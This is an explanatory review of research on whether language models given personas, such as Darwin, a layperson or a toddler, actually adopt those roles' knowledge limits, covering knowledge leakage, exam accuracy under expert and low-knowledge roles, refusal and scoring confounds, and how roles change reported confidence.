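# Do language models adopt the knowledge limits of the roles they are assigned?

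## What it would mean for a model to take on a role's ignorance

A large language model is a computer program that writes by predicting which words come next. People can assign it a role with a persona prompt, such as "You are a layperson" or "You are Marie Curie", and the role is usually someone who knows far less than the model. For example, *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) uses a prompt that casts the model as Charles Darwin in Victorian England around 1882, the last year of his life. The prompt describes him as a careful and modest naturalist who cannot know about Mendelian genetics, DNA, molecular biology or any science after 1882, and it tells the model never to break character. It is placed in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before the conversation starts.

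Suppose someone asks a model playing Darwin what DNA is. It might reply that it does not know the word. It might wrongly guess that the letters are the initials of a learned society. It might say that the term is unfamiliar but later, when asked why children resemble their parents, suggest that every cell probably carries instructions on a long paired thread, written in four chemicals. Or it might explain, in courteous Victorian sentences, that deoxyribonucleic acid is a double helix. The last reply adopts Darwin's voice but none of the limits on his knowledge, while the other three are harder to judge.

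### What the role says, what it answers, what the model represents

Stated ignorance is what the model says, in the role, about its own knowledge, such as "I do not know the word." Effective ignorance means that the answers show no trace of knowledge the role lacks, whatever the role says about himself. The Darwin who says he does not know the term and then describes a paired thread states his ignorance but is not effectively ignorant, which is usually called knowledge leakage. The Darwin who guesses at a learned society states no ignorance, but he may well be effectively ignorant, since a real Victorian could have made the same guess. Even a plain "I do not know" is only weak evidence of effective ignorance, because his later answers about heredity could still reveal knowledge that Darwin lacked.

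A model can deny knowing something in its role while still drawing on that knowledge in other answers. In *Can LLMs Ignore What They Know?* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026), models played survey respondents who, according to the prompt, had never heard of a particular product or organisation. The researchers asked two models 96 questions each about whether the respondent knew the item, and no respondent claimed to. Ratings are harder to check because no rating is correct, so the researchers invented a similar name for each real item ("Psyllyer humb" for psyllium husk, a fibre supplement) and had the same respondent rate both on a seven-point scale. Someone who has heard of neither should rate them about alike, but across five models, real items with a good documented record scored 0.32 points higher than their invented counterparts. Asking the respondents what they knew would not have revealed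 this gap, though it is small and, as Lee and colleagues acknowledge, may come partly from the look of the words rather than from stored knowledge.

A model playing a role sometimes says that its character doesn't know something and reveals it in the same reply. In *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models*, Zhang (2026) built scenes in which a game character overhears people talking about a hidden object in a language he does not speak, and a companion asks what they said. The model can translate the foreign sentence, which is included in its input. One character answered, "They're talking about some envelope, but I can't understand a word they're saying," and added that it had something to do with the parking lot. Ten of 11 open-weight models (whose parameters anyone can download) correctly stated, out of character, that the character could not understand the speech in at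 least 87% of scenes. In the scenes where they stated this, their characters still used the content 68 percentage points more often than guessing would explain. The characters played by five of six proprietary models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, rarely used it, so this failure is not inevitable for language models.

A role might also change what the model itself represents as true. Researchers study this with a truth probe, a simple classifier that learns to tell true statements from false ones using the model's activations, the long lists of numbers it computes while processing a sentence. Sturgeon and colleagues trained theirs on 800 true and 800 false statements. They then took new statements, read the activations at the last word or word fragment, and compared the probe's scores with and without the role. For example, "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves" is false,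 but Darwin's contemporaries accepted it. If its score moves well into the range of true statements when the model plays Darwin, the role has changed something beyond the wording of the replies. However, the probe may be tracking how likely a sentence is to occur rather than whether the model represents it as true, and Sturgeon and colleagues use "belief" only as shorthand.

People, at least, can act convincingly ignorant without any such internal change. In *Pretending Not to Know Reveals a Capacity for Model-Based Self-Simulation*, Mazor, Firestone and Phillips (2026) had 1,001 adults play Battleship or Hangman, sometimes normally and sometimes with the solution on the screen while pretending not to know it. In Battleship the pretenders took about 16 guesses, as they did in real games. In Hangman they made more mistakes on the same words that are hard to guess in real games. Other players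 who watched replays could not tell pretence from real play, but statistical analysis showed that the pretenders overacted. Their guesses were a little less sensible than real ones, and in Hangman they made nearly one extra wrong guess per game. It seems fair to hold a model to roughly this standard, which is demanding but does not require forgetting the answer.

### Missing facts, missing skill and false belief

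A role may lack a fact, as Darwin does not know about DNA. It may also lack a skill, like a pupil who cannot yet subtract when a column needs borrowing, or include a false belief, such as Darwin's belief in the aether. A model may well respect one of these limits and ignore another, and a test that suits one kind of limit can give misleading results for another.

A model playing a role that lacks a fact should either say that it does not know or guess no better than chance. The tester must first check that the model has the fact, since a model without it could give the same answers without adopting the role's limits. *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (Asai, Lin and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses only historical events that the model could date correctly when no limit applied. The tester must also ask about the fact indirectly. In an example from *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?*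 (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a model is told to answer as if its knowledge ended in 2018, then asked the year of the Tokyo Olympics. The question does not mention the pandemic. Anyone in 2018 would have said 2020, so a model that answers 2021 has used later knowledge.

A missing skill looks different from a missing fact. The pupil understands the question and will normally write something down, so "I don't know" is often the wrong reply, and a random number is hardly better. The model should be judged on how often its pupil fails, on which problems, and whether real pupils of that age fail at a similar rate. One correct answer doesn't show that the model has stepped outside the role, as one correct account of DNA would if it were playing Darwin. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, a 2026 paper, treats missing facts and missing skills as related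 but distinct difficulties. It reports that models struggle to "unknow" facts, and that it can be hard to get them to attack a problem by a wrong method that a real person might use.

False belief is the strictest of the three because it requires one particular wrong answer. A pupil who always subtracts the smaller digit from the larger will confidently answer 45 to 52 − 17, but he will get 58 − 23 right because it needs no borrowing. A simulation has to reproduce both results, and keep doing so while a teacher explains the mistake, unless the role is supposed to learn. *Too Smart for Its Own Good?* (Xu, Beigman Klebanov and Mikeska, 2026) checks simulated pupils for two kinds of lapse. The pupil may use knowledge or a procedure beyond his profile, or he may show too much insight into himself, by recognising his own misconception or by learning from the conversation when the profile requires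 him to stay the same.

For the same reason, a model playing Darwin fails if it claims to have no opinion on the aether, though it would be right to claim none on DNA. Sturgeon and colleagues separate these cases by sorting their statements into groups that include falsehoods that people of the period accepted, falsehoods on similar topics that they would have rejected, and modern truths that they could not have known.

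### Accuracy, chance level and abstention

Much of the evidence comes from multiple-choice exams, where accuracy is the share of questions the model gets right. The chance level is the accuracy expected from blind guessing, which is one divided by the number of options. GPQA Diamond has 198 graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics, each with four options, so a role that knows nothing should score 25%, or about 50 correct answers. Luck typically moves that score up or down by about three percentage points. On *MMLU-Pro* (2024), a broad exam with ten options per question, the same role should score 10%.

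Few roles imply total ignorance. If someone in a role knows a share *p* of the answers and guesses at random among *k* options on the rest, their expected accuracy is *p* + (1 − *p*)/*k*. A layperson who knows one answer in ten should score 32.5% with four options and 19% with ten.

Suppose a model scores 80% on a four-option exam when it answers as itself. If it scores 78% as a toddler, the role has changed little except perhaps the tone. Effective ignorance would put the score near 25%, the rate expected from guessing. A score of 3% would not make the model a more convincing toddler, because to miss that consistently it has to recognise the right answers and avoid them. This would be an extreme form of the Hangman players' overacting. A false belief could also push the score towards zero, but only on questions where the belief points to a wrong option.

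Scores somewhat above chance also need careful interpretation. In *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025) compared 27 models on 15 tests, with and without the answer options visible. Large models that could reason after seeing the options did significantly better than they did on free-text versions, because the options give away information. This applies mainly to reasoning models, which developers train by reinforcement learning (rewarding outputs that succeed) to write out intermediate steps before answering. A model that scores 35% while playing a toddler may have beaten chance through test-taking skill, which a real toddler would lack, rather than knowledge of chemistry.

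Accuracy is harder to interpret when a model playing a role abstains, either by declining to answer or by saying that it lacks the knowledge. Suppose it abstains on 60 of 100 four-option questions and guesses on the other 40, getting 10 right. Its accuracy is 10% over all the questions and 25% over those it answered, and only the second figure can sensibly be compared with chance. *Concept Incongruence* (2025), a study of role-played historical figures, reports accuracy on answered questions separately, partly for this reason. It also counts abstentions and answers separately, because a model can say that the role cannot know the answer and then give it in the same reply.

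### Why a good simulation should have limits

Whether we should expect a model to take on a role's ignorance depends on how it was trained. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection of books, articles, computer code and conversations. Much of that text comes from people who are mistaken or do not know, and predicting it well means predicting their mistakes. In post-training, developers turn this text predictor into a helpful assistant, using dialogues between a user and an assistant and reinforcing the replies they prefer, including accurate ones. So when the role is a poor student, pretraining may well lead the model to reproduce the student's mistakes, while post-training leads it to answer correctly.

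*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) sets out one version of the role-simulator view, in which a language model is something like an author. It learns to simulate many characters in pretraining, and post-training refines one of them, the Assistant whom users normally talk to. Darwin is then another character the model simulates, and what he knows can differ from what the model knows. If this view is right, a good simulation of a limited character should reproduce the character's limits as well as his expertise, which experiments can test. *Large language models are able to downplay their cognitive abilities* (Milička, Marklová and colleagues, 2024) considers two possibilities. Models may give every role the greatest ability they have, whatever the context, or they may aim to simulate the role faithfully, including its imperfections. In the paper's opening example,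 GPT-4 plays a father without a calculator, who behaves as if he could not work out an exact result that the model's default assistant gets right.

This prediction is hard to test cleanly because an author can also write a character badly. Marks and colleagues discuss a character who says that water boils at 50°C. The author may have meant him to be wrong, or may not have known better. Similarly, if a model playing Darwin mentions the double helix, it may not be simulating Darwin in any serious sense, or it may be simulating him poorly, and one slip isn't enough to tell which. Repeatedly staying within Darwin's knowledge would be better evidence of simulation, provided that the model has been shown to have the knowledge it leaves out.

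The answer matters in practice, whatever happens to the theory. People who write "you are a beginner" into a prompt want to know whether it makes the answers worse or only simplifies their style. Trainee teachers practise on simulated pupils like those Xu and colleagues examined. If a simulated pupil suddenly understands borrowing in subtraction, the trainee may think a poor explanation worked. Market researchers have one model play a thousand respondents, some of whom are supposed to have never heard of the product.

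A language model's forecasts are hard to test because the model may already have read the outcome. Gao and colleagues compare it with an older kind of statistical model, which researchers can train from scratch on a company's share prices from 1960 to 2010 and then test fairly on the years to 2015. A language model may have seen those later prices in pretraining, so a good score could come from memory. A prompted cutoff, which instructs the model to answer as if its knowledge ended in 2010, would be a simple remedy if the model's forecasts, and not just its statements about itself, used no information from after that date.

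## Experts, laypeople and toddlers sitting graduate-level exams

Companies that build language models have long advised users to assign the models a role. Google's guide for developers lists this as a best practice, and OpenAI's materials suggest casting the model as a world-class Python programmer. The reasoning is that experts write more correct answers than other people, so a model imitating an expert should get more questions right. By the same reasoning, a model imitating a toddler should get fewer right, and on a hard enough exam it should do no better than guessing.

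Salewski and colleagues reported in 2023 that models did better when impersonating an expert in the right field, but a larger test by Zheng, Pei and colleagues (2024), *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful*, found no such benefit. The test covered 162 roles and open-weight models from four families. Most of the roles were occupations, such as lawyer or software engineer, and the rest were relations, such as mother or friend. The models answered 2,410 questions from MMLU, the older and easier four-option exam on which MMLU-Pro builds. No role significantly improved accuracy over using none, and some reduced it. Choosing the best role for each question in hindsight would have raised accuracy significantly, but methods for predicting that role often did no better than picking one at random, which suggests that much of a role's effect on any single answer is noise.

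### The Wharton study

*Playing Pretend* (Basil, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025), a study from a laboratory at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, gave six models both expert roles and roles that know very little. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, o3-mini and o4-mini from OpenAI, and Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash from Google. They answered all 198 questions of GPQA Diamond and 300 MMLU-Pro questions on engineering, law and chemistry. People with a doctorate in the relevant field get about 65% of GPQA questions right, while skilled people from other fields get 34%, even with unrestricted access to the web.

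The prompt had twelve versions. One assigned no role and served as the baseline. Eight cast the model as "a world-class expert" in a field such as physics, law or history, "with deep knowledge across all areas of the field". The other three cast it as a layperson "with no special training in this subject", a young child who "thinks they understand the world but sometimes mixes things up", and a four-year-old toddler who "thinks the moon is made of cheese".

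Models often answer the same question differently from one run to the next. Lennart Meincke, one of the researchers, told the school's magazine, Knowledge at Wharton, that a model asked a hard question 25 or 30 times may get it right only a few times. The researchers therefore asked every question 25 times under each prompt, which gave 4,950 answers per model and prompt on GPQA and 7,500 on MMLU-Pro.

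Expert roles did not reliably improve performance. On GPQA, none of them significantly improved any model, and matching the expert to the subject of the question did not help. On MMLU-Pro, Gemini 2.0 Flash did modestly better under five expert roles, including a gain of 8.9 percentage points as an engineering expert. The other five models showed no significant gain from any expert role on that benchmark, and there were nine significant losses.

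Roles with little knowledge often lowered accuracy, but not always. On GPQA, o4-mini did worse as a layperson, a young child and a toddler, and GPT-4o did worse as a toddler. On MMLU-Pro, Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse as a layperson and a toddler. According to Knowledge at Wharton, the toddler role lowered accuracy in four of the six models.

One result went the other way. On GPQA, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 9.8 percentage points higher in the role of a young child who mixes things up than with no role (uncertainty interval 2.9 to 16.4 points, p = 0.005). Basil and colleagues call this a quirk of the model, and it may partly be luck. Even if no role had any effect, a study making 50 independent comparisons would have about a one-in-five chance of finding at least one result this strong.

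### How far the scores fall towards guessing

A significant drop in accuracy shows that a role had an effect, but not that the model was only guessing, which would score about 25% on GPQA. A model playing a layperson convincingly should not do much better than that, since skilled non-experts with web access scored 34%.

The Wharton results mostly rule this out. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored higher as a young child than it did without the role, so it was clearly not guessing. In the toddler role, a model that normally gets 60% right would lose 35 points by guessing, about five times the margin of error on the young-child result. Even a model that normally gets 35% right would lose ten points. Losses that large should have been easy to detect, yet only two of the six models, o4-mini and GPT-4o, scored significantly lower on GPQA as a toddler. The other four probably still answered from their own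 knowledge. The significant losses for o4-mini and GPT-4o could be anywhere from small to very large.

Studies that vary the role's schooling in small steps find a similar result. Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Personas*, gave nine open-weight models 27 tasks, including 14 subjects from MMLU-Pro, and six levels of education from "uneducated" to graduate level. Each step up raised accuracy by an average of 0.7 percentage points, or about 3.5 points from the lowest level to the highest, which is far less than the difference schooling makes to people. In the largest Llama and Gemma models, accuracy did tend to rise in order of education, so the role's education level does affect their answers, but only slightly. Explicitly telling the models to match the knowledge expected of the role brought no consistent improvement.

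*A Large-Scale Evaluation of Role-Enhanced Zero-Shot Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Khan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on algebra problems, elementary science and trivia, both as an "expert" in the field and as an "amateur". Every score was lower in the amateur role, but the drop was under 6% in 15 of 18 comparisons. The largest drop was about 21%, for a small Llama model on the science questions.

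All these models are now old. The closest test on models from 2026 uses much easier questions, but it compares the models with real children. Balog and Bakken (2026), in *"Act Like a 5th Grader" is Not Enough*, collected more than 71,000 answers to reading tests from 2,359 Norwegian pupils aged eight to 11. They told models to answer as a typical fifth-grader of ten or 11, and added that such a pupil may not always be right. The real pupils got 68.7% right. Guessing would have scored 37.8%, which is above 25% because many questions were true-or-false. GPT-5.4 scored 97.4% as a fifth-grader, and Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 98.5%.

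Under the rough assumption that pupils knew some answers and guessed the rest, the real pupils knew about 50% of the answers, while GPT-5.4's simulated pupil knew 96%. Real classes contain strong and weak readers, but nearly all the simulated pupils scored close to the maximum. By a standard measure of how far two distributions differ, pure guessing came closer to the real classes' scores than any of the six models did.

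This result shows that a plain instruction achieves little, even when it permits wrong answers. But the pupil has the text containing the answer, so the test is of missing skill rather than missing facts, and it doesn't show whether GPT-5.4 could play someone who has never heard of a covalent bond. Balog and Bakken got closer to the real pupils by limiting what the model could use. Their simulator first extracts a fixed number of points from the text and then answers from those alone, to imitate a child's limited working memory. Other work on simulated exam candidates has had similar problems. *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction* (2026) surveys this work and notes that highly capable models were particularly bad at suppressing their knowledge.

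### When refusals pass for lost knowledge

A low score would not show that a model had adopted its role's knowledge limits, because a model can score badly on questions it is able to answer. The clearest example in the Wharton study is Gemini 2.5 Flash, which often declined to answer when playing an expert in the wrong field, such as an economist given a physics question, usually on the grounds that it lacked the expertise. On average it declined 10.56 of the 25 trials per question, or 42%.

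Suppose the model gets 70% right when it answers. It answers 14.44 of 25 trials, so it gets about 10.1 right. If refusals count as wrong, its score is 40%. Anyone who saw only the scores of 70% without the role and 40% with it would conclude that the model knew much less physics when playing an economist, even though its accuracy on the questions it answered had not changed.

A role that really lacked the knowledge on those 42% of trials, and guessed among four options, would get about 2.6 more answers right and score 51%. Refusing therefore lowers a role's score more than ignorance would. This calculation assumes that the model declines easy and hard questions at the same rate. If it declines mostly hard ones, its accuracy on the rest will overstate what it knows, and some of the apparent loss of knowledge will be real.

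These refusals are still the closest the study comes to showing a model keeping to a role's knowledge limit. When playing an economist, the model says it doesn't know the answer, as a modest economist might. The researchers could test whether it can still use the knowledge by making it choose an option anyway. A score of 25% on the questions it had declined would mean the role had changed what the model could use, while a score near its usual level would mean the role had changed only its willingness to answer.

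The model also applies the limit inconsistently. It scored higher as a young child than as itself, so it is unlikely to have declined two questions in five in that role. It seems to have treated an economist's ignorance of physics as a reason not to answer, but not a young child's. This may be because naming a field draws attention to where the expertise ends, while "young child" mostly suggests a tone of voice.

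Scores can also fall to chance level or below because of how the model writes its answer. Khan and colleagues had models solve five-option algebra problems while playing a poet. GPT-4o mini, which got 79% right in its best expert role, scored 20.1% as a poet, almost exactly the 20% expected from guessing. But as a poet it got 78% of trivia questions right, against 81% as an expert, and as a comedian it solved 77% of the algebra problems. Gemma 2 9B scored just 3.9% on the algebra as a poet, far below chance. The scoring program searched each reply for an option letter and marked the reply wrong if it found none. The poets probably wrote their answers in a form the program couldn't read.

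An expert role can also lower a model's score to chance. Zhuang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Enhancement*, wrote the same expert role in eight languages and tested it on MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of part of MMLU. The small model Llama 3 8B got 53.9% right with no role and 24.9% with the role written in Khmer. The lower score is about what one would expect from a model playing a toddler perfectly. Presumably the instruction confused the model. A score at chance level is therefore weak evidence that a model has adopted a role's ignorance, unless the researchers also report refusals and unreadable answers and show that the model can follow other roles in the same format.

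### Prompts that invite mistakes

The wording of the Wharton prompts makes the accuracy losses harder to interpret. The child prompt describes someone who "mixes things up", so a model that picks a wrong option may simply be following that description. The toddler prompt includes a false belief about the moon, which is irrelevant to organic chemistry but suggests that silly answers are welcome. Neither prompt specifies what the role has or has not learned. The layperson prompt mentions only a lack of training, yet it also lowered accuracy for o4-mini on GPQA and for Gemini 2.0 Flash on MMLU-Pro, so hints about mistakes can't explain all of the losses.

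Another part of the set-up worked in the opposite direction, because every run began with the standard system prompt for GPQA, "You are a very intelligent assistant, who follows instructions directly." A model asked to be a toddler was therefore also told that it was very intelligent. This may explain some of the toddler's success, and the experiment would have been more convincing if the role had replaced that sentence.

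Senthil Kumar, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Simulate Personas with Reversed Performance?*, had models solve 100 grade-school word problems while playing a middle-school pupil who is bad at mathematics. In early trials, a single sentence saying that the pupil was below average made no difference to the output. The researchers then wrote a long description of a pupil who makes careless errors, counts on fingers and gives up easily, and explicitly told the model to make realistic mistakes and label them in its working. The problems were not multiple choice, so guessing would score close to zero.

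With that prompt, GPT-4o fell from 97.6% to 79.3% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 99% to 74%. OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model, stayed at 99%. Its pupil hesitated and made slips in the working, then noticed them and reached the right answer. A second model compared o1's weak and strong pupils and rated the contrast between them 2.7 on a scale from 1 to 3, so the pupil's manner clearly changed even though his accuracy didn't. Senthil Kumar and colleagues suggest that o1's training to check and correct its own work may be responsible. But not every reasoning model keeps its accuracy on every task, since o4-mini was the model that lost accuracy under all three low-knowledge roles on GPQA.

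The researchers also asked each model to reconsider whether its answer suited the pupil and to revise it. Claude's score then dropped from 74% to 27%, while o1's again stayed at 99%. Claude could play a weak pupil when pressed, but its score seems to reflect how firmly the prompt calls for errors. The design doesn't tie the 27% to what a particular pupil would know, and the researchers say they were testing whether models follow instructions, not whether the pupils were realistic.

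Multiple-choice exams also pose a problem because they offer no "I don't know" option. A real layperson would want to give that answer to a question about reaction mechanisms. A model playing a layperson has to break the format, choose at random or pick an option it represents as wrong, and these produce very different scores for the same level of ignorance. Adding "I don't know" as a fifth option would help, but it would measure only whether the model says it doesn't know.

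One way around this is to ask questions with no right answer, as Lee and colleagues did with their survey respondents and invented products. Their models, from the GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.5 families, are also much newer than those in the Wharton study. For household chemicals with documented hazards, respondents who had supposedly never heard of the substance rated it 0.57 points lower than its invented counterpart. Familiarity alone is unlikely to explain this, because real names raised ratings for most kinds of item. The respondents seem to have drawn on the model's knowledge of the hazard, which an exam score would not have revealed.

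### Irrelevant details and expert roles

A role can lower a model's accuracy even when it implies nothing about knowledge, so a model's lower score when playing a toddler may not come entirely from imitating a toddler's ignorance. Luz de Araujo and colleagues measured this effect by telling models only that they had a certain name or favourite colour, which should not affect a physics answer. In some cases, the worst such detail lowered accuracy by almost 30 percentage points. Depending on the model and the kind of detail, between 14% and 59% of tasks showed a significant effect, usually a loss of accuracy.

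The measure is harsh because it takes the worst result from 12 names or six colours, and an average name lowers the score much less. But if "Your favourite color is green" can lower a score, then a small loss under "You are a layperson" in the Wharton results may have nothing to do with laypeople. A better design would compare each low-knowledge role with several irrelevant ones of similar length, as well as with no role.

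The same caution applies to experts, and it helps explain why studies of them disagree. In *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026) found that expert roles lowered accuracy on MMLU from 71.6% with no role to 68.0% with a minimal expert description and 66.3% with a long one. In one example, a model with no role correctly worked out the chance of rolling at least three with two dice, but as a mathematics expert it miscounted the outcomes. Hu and colleagues suggest that the role makes the model focus on following instructions at the expense of recalling facts. That would fit the larger drop with the long description, but they do not test the explanation directly.

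The same kind of expert description improved scores on other tasks, including writing, extracting information and giving structured answers in science. Assigning the role of "safety monitor" raised the share of harmful requests that the model refused on one test from 53.2% to 70.9%. Models that had learned to reason from another model's worked solutions improved on reasoning, coding and science under any role, even one that didn't suit the question. The expert's knowledge seems unlikely to explain these gains, and simply having more text in the prompt may have been enough.

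Khan and colleagues report the most favourable results for expert roles. Across 20 models and seven tests, an expert role combined with an instruction to think step by step beat the better of two ordinary prompts in about two thirds of cases. But for each model and test they show only the best combination of role and position in the prompt, and the best of several attempts will often beat a single baseline by luck. The largest gain also looks suspicious. Gemma 3 12B rose from 23% to 67% on the five-option algebra problems, but 23% is close to guessing, and the same model got about 85% of another set of maths problems right without any role. The expert prompt may mainly have got the model to state its answer in a readable form.

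Expert roles do sometimes seem to produce more modest gains. Zhuang and colleagues found that an expert role in English raised Qwen3-32B's accuracy on MMLU from 84.1% to 85.6% but slightly lowered that of the smallest Qwen3 model. Together with the Wharton study, this suggests that an expert role typically changes accuracy by a few points at most, and that the model and the wording determine whether it rises or falls.

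The effect of a role on how an answer reads is easier to see. In *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?*, Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o mini answer 1,140 open questions with and without an expert role chosen from a set of 38, including cardiologist and corporate lawyer. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored the answers from one to five without being shown which prompt had produced them. With the best method of choosing a role, the score for depth of expertise rose from 3.64 to 3.92, while clarity fell from 4.90 to 4.55. Accuracy barely changed, from 4.05 to 4.01. The answers became longer, with more caveats and specialist terms. This helped in advice about chest pain but was a drawback in explanations of how interest rates affect inflation.

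## How a role changes the confidence a model reports

An expert role tends to change how a model's answers read more than whether they are right. A role could likewise change the confidence a model reports without a matching change in accuracy. For example, a model playing a layperson might predict that it will get four out of ten questions right, but this prediction may bear no relation to its actual score.

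### Measuring the gap between confidence and accuracy

Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the share of answers that are right. If a well-calibrated model says that it is 80% sure of each of 100 answers, about 80 of them will be right. The usual measure of how far a model falls short is expected calibration error, or ECE. Researchers sort the model's predictions into bins by stated confidence, often ten bins of ten percentage points each. In each bin they find the difference between average confidence and accuracy, ignoring its sign, and then they average the differences, with larger bins counting for more:

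ECE = Σ (*n*/*N*) × |accuracy − confidence|

Here *n* is the number of predictions in a bin and *N* is the total. Suppose a model gives 60 answers with 90% confidence and gets 42 of them (70%) right, then gives 40 answers with 60% confidence and gets 24 (60%) right. The first bin is off by 20 points and the second by none, so the ECE is 0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × 0, or 12 points.

In a hypothetical ten-question exam, a model gets five answers right whatever role it plays. It predicts eight correct answers as an "expert" and four as a "layperson". Each role makes a single prediction, so there is only one bin. The error is |0.5 − 0.8| = 0.3, or 30 points, for the expert and |0.5 − 0.4| = 0.1, or 10 points, for the layperson. The layperson looks better calibrated, although the model answered equally well in both roles. The measure also does not show that the expert is overconfident and the layperson underconfident.

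A real layperson who knows one answer in ten will get about three right by guessing the rest, so a prediction of three or four is accurate. The model playing a layperson makes the same prediction but gets five right. Lower confidence is therefore evidence that a model has adopted the role's knowledge limit only if its accuracy also falls.

People are not perfectly calibrated either. Don Moore and Paul Healy reported in 2008 that people tend to overestimate their scores on hard tests and underestimate them on easy ones. But people's confidence still carries information about whether they are right. *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025) compared models with people who answered ten questions each online. The human participants put their chance of being right at 50:50 for nearly 35% of answers, more often than any other figure. Their accuracy fell by roughly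 half a percentage point for each point their confidence fell.

A model can have a low expected calibration error (ECE) even when its confidence is useless for spotting its mistakes. Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, describe a case in which GPT-4 got 93.6% of a set of grade-school maths problems right and gave 100% confidence every time. Its ECE was only 6.4 points.

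### Higher estimates for experts than for laypeople

The main study of roles and confidence is *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* by Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025). They tested Llama-3-70B, Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4o on physics, chemistry and biology, using high-school and college questions from MMLU and harder ones from GPQA. They gave the models ten questions at a time and asked for the answers as option letters, without explanation. In a separate prompt, they showed the same ten questions and asked only for an estimate, from zero to ten, of how many answers would be right.

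Even without a role, GPT-4o predicted a higher score when it answered the questions and estimated its score in the same reply. On ten GPQA physics questions, it predicted 70.6% on average, compared with 57.8% when it estimated without answering. Its accuracy was about 41% either way. GPT-4o's estimates followed the difficulty of the questions somewhat better than those of Llama and Claude, which changed little with difficulty.

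Xu, Wen and colleagues then gave the model the roles of an expert in the subject, a "layman" and a randomly chosen person. For each role they calculated an overplacement score, the gap between confidence and accuracy in that role minus the same gap without a role. If accuracy is the same in both cases, it cancels out, and the score is the difference between the two estimates. In the invented exam, suppose the model predicts six correct answers when it has no role. The expert's overplacement is then (8 − 5) − (6 − 5) = 2 questions, and the layperson's is (4 − 5) − (6 − 5) = −2.

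All three models gave higher confidence estimates for the expert and lower ones for the layman, while accuracy stayed about the same. Llama and GPT-4o also gave low estimates for the randomly chosen person, but Claude's were close to its estimates for itself. Xu, Wen and colleagues present the results for each role only as bar charts, so the direction of these effects is clearer than their size.

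### Predicting one's own score and someone else's

The prompts in the paper's appendix show that the model played a layman when it answered the questions but judged a layman from outside when it estimated the number of correct answers. To get the answers, the researchers told the model "You are a layman". To get the estimate, they described a third person, called A, who is a layman in the subject, and asked how many questions A could answer correctly. These prompts do not support reading the result as a model that feels less sure of itself when it plays a layman. *Mitigating Overconfidence in Large Language Models*, apparently an earlier version of the same research, likewise describes the estimation part as the models' "assessment of experts and laymen".

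A forecast that a layman will get four out of ten GPQA questions right may be too high, since even skilled people from other fields get only about a third right. It looks underconfident only because the researchers compared it with the score of a model playing a layman, which answered physics questions better than a layman would. Similarly, a forecast of six or seven out of ten for the expert would be about right for someone with a doctorate in the field, but far too high for GPT-4o playing one.

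The test with experts and laymen mainly shows that the models can estimate reasonably well what different people know but do not use those estimates when they answer as those people. Most of the open-weight models tested on Zhang's scenes of overheard speech failed in a similar way.

In the prompts about race, gender and age, by contrast, the model estimated its own score in the role. It was told, for example, that it was an Asian woman in a certain age group, and asked how many questions "you can answer correctly". Llama and Claude were underconfident in every group, and more so as women than as men or non-binary people. They were also less confident as people aged 18 to 24 or over 55 than as people in between, though their accuracy hardly changed across groups. GPT-4o's confidence was nearly the same for all groups.

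The paper contradicts itself on how the Asian role affects confidence. Its introduction describes that role as more confident than the others, but its results section reports that Llama was especially underconfident in the Asian role, and Claude in both the Asian and white roles. The conclusion also lists the Asian role among those that lower confidence. It is safer not to conclude whether the role raises or lowers confidence.

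These self-estimates are the better evidence that a role's reputation for knowledge can change what a model reports about itself without a matching change in its answers. A person's gender is not a useful predictor of whether they can solve a particular physics problem, so Llama and Claude were probably drawing on stereotypes. Their estimates also responded less to the difficulty of the questions than the other models' estimates did. Perhaps they relied on the description of the person because they were poor at judging how hard the questions were, although two models are too few to establish this.

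The evidence has other weaknesses. Xu, Wen and colleagues acknowledge that asking for the estimate separately can make models underconfident on easy questions, which may account for some of the low confidence across all groups. A reply of ten option letters also gives a role little opportunity to show ignorance. The researchers never asked a model playing a layman how many questions it would get right itself. In a fuller test, they would ask for that estimate before the exam, ask afterwards how many answers were correct, and compare both estimates with the layman's score and with the forecast for somebody else. If the model had adopted the layman's limits, its estimates for itself and its score would both fall.

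### Why confident and cautious roles made little difference

An earlier experiment found almost no effect. In 2023, Xiong and colleagues began a prompt with either "You are a confident GPT" or "You are a cautious GPT", then asked ChatGPT to work through each question and give an answer with a confidence from 0 to 100%. The expected calibration error (ECE) was 27.4 points for the confident role and 28.1 for the cautious one, and the spread of confidence levels looked similar for both.

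The model had almost no room to raise its confidence in the confident role. It got 71% of the questions right, so if it was overconfident in every bin, its average confidence must have been about 98%. That can't explain why its confidence didn't fall in the cautious role, where it had plenty of room to go lower.

The results probably differ from the later study's partly because "confident" and "cautious" describe a manner, while "expert" and "layman" describe what someone knows. Also, the prompt still called the model a GPT, so it did not have to estimate a different person's abilities.

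The way the researchers asked for confidence probably mattered too. ChatGPT rated an answer it had just worked out, whereas the models in the later study rated A's chances, or their own, without seeing any answers. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) tested part of this difference by presenting the same answer to a multiple-choice question either as the model's own reply or as part of the user's message. Models were more confident in the answer when it appeared to be their own. Having just produced an answer may therefore keep a model's confidence high whatever its role, and asking about somebody else would avoid that effect.

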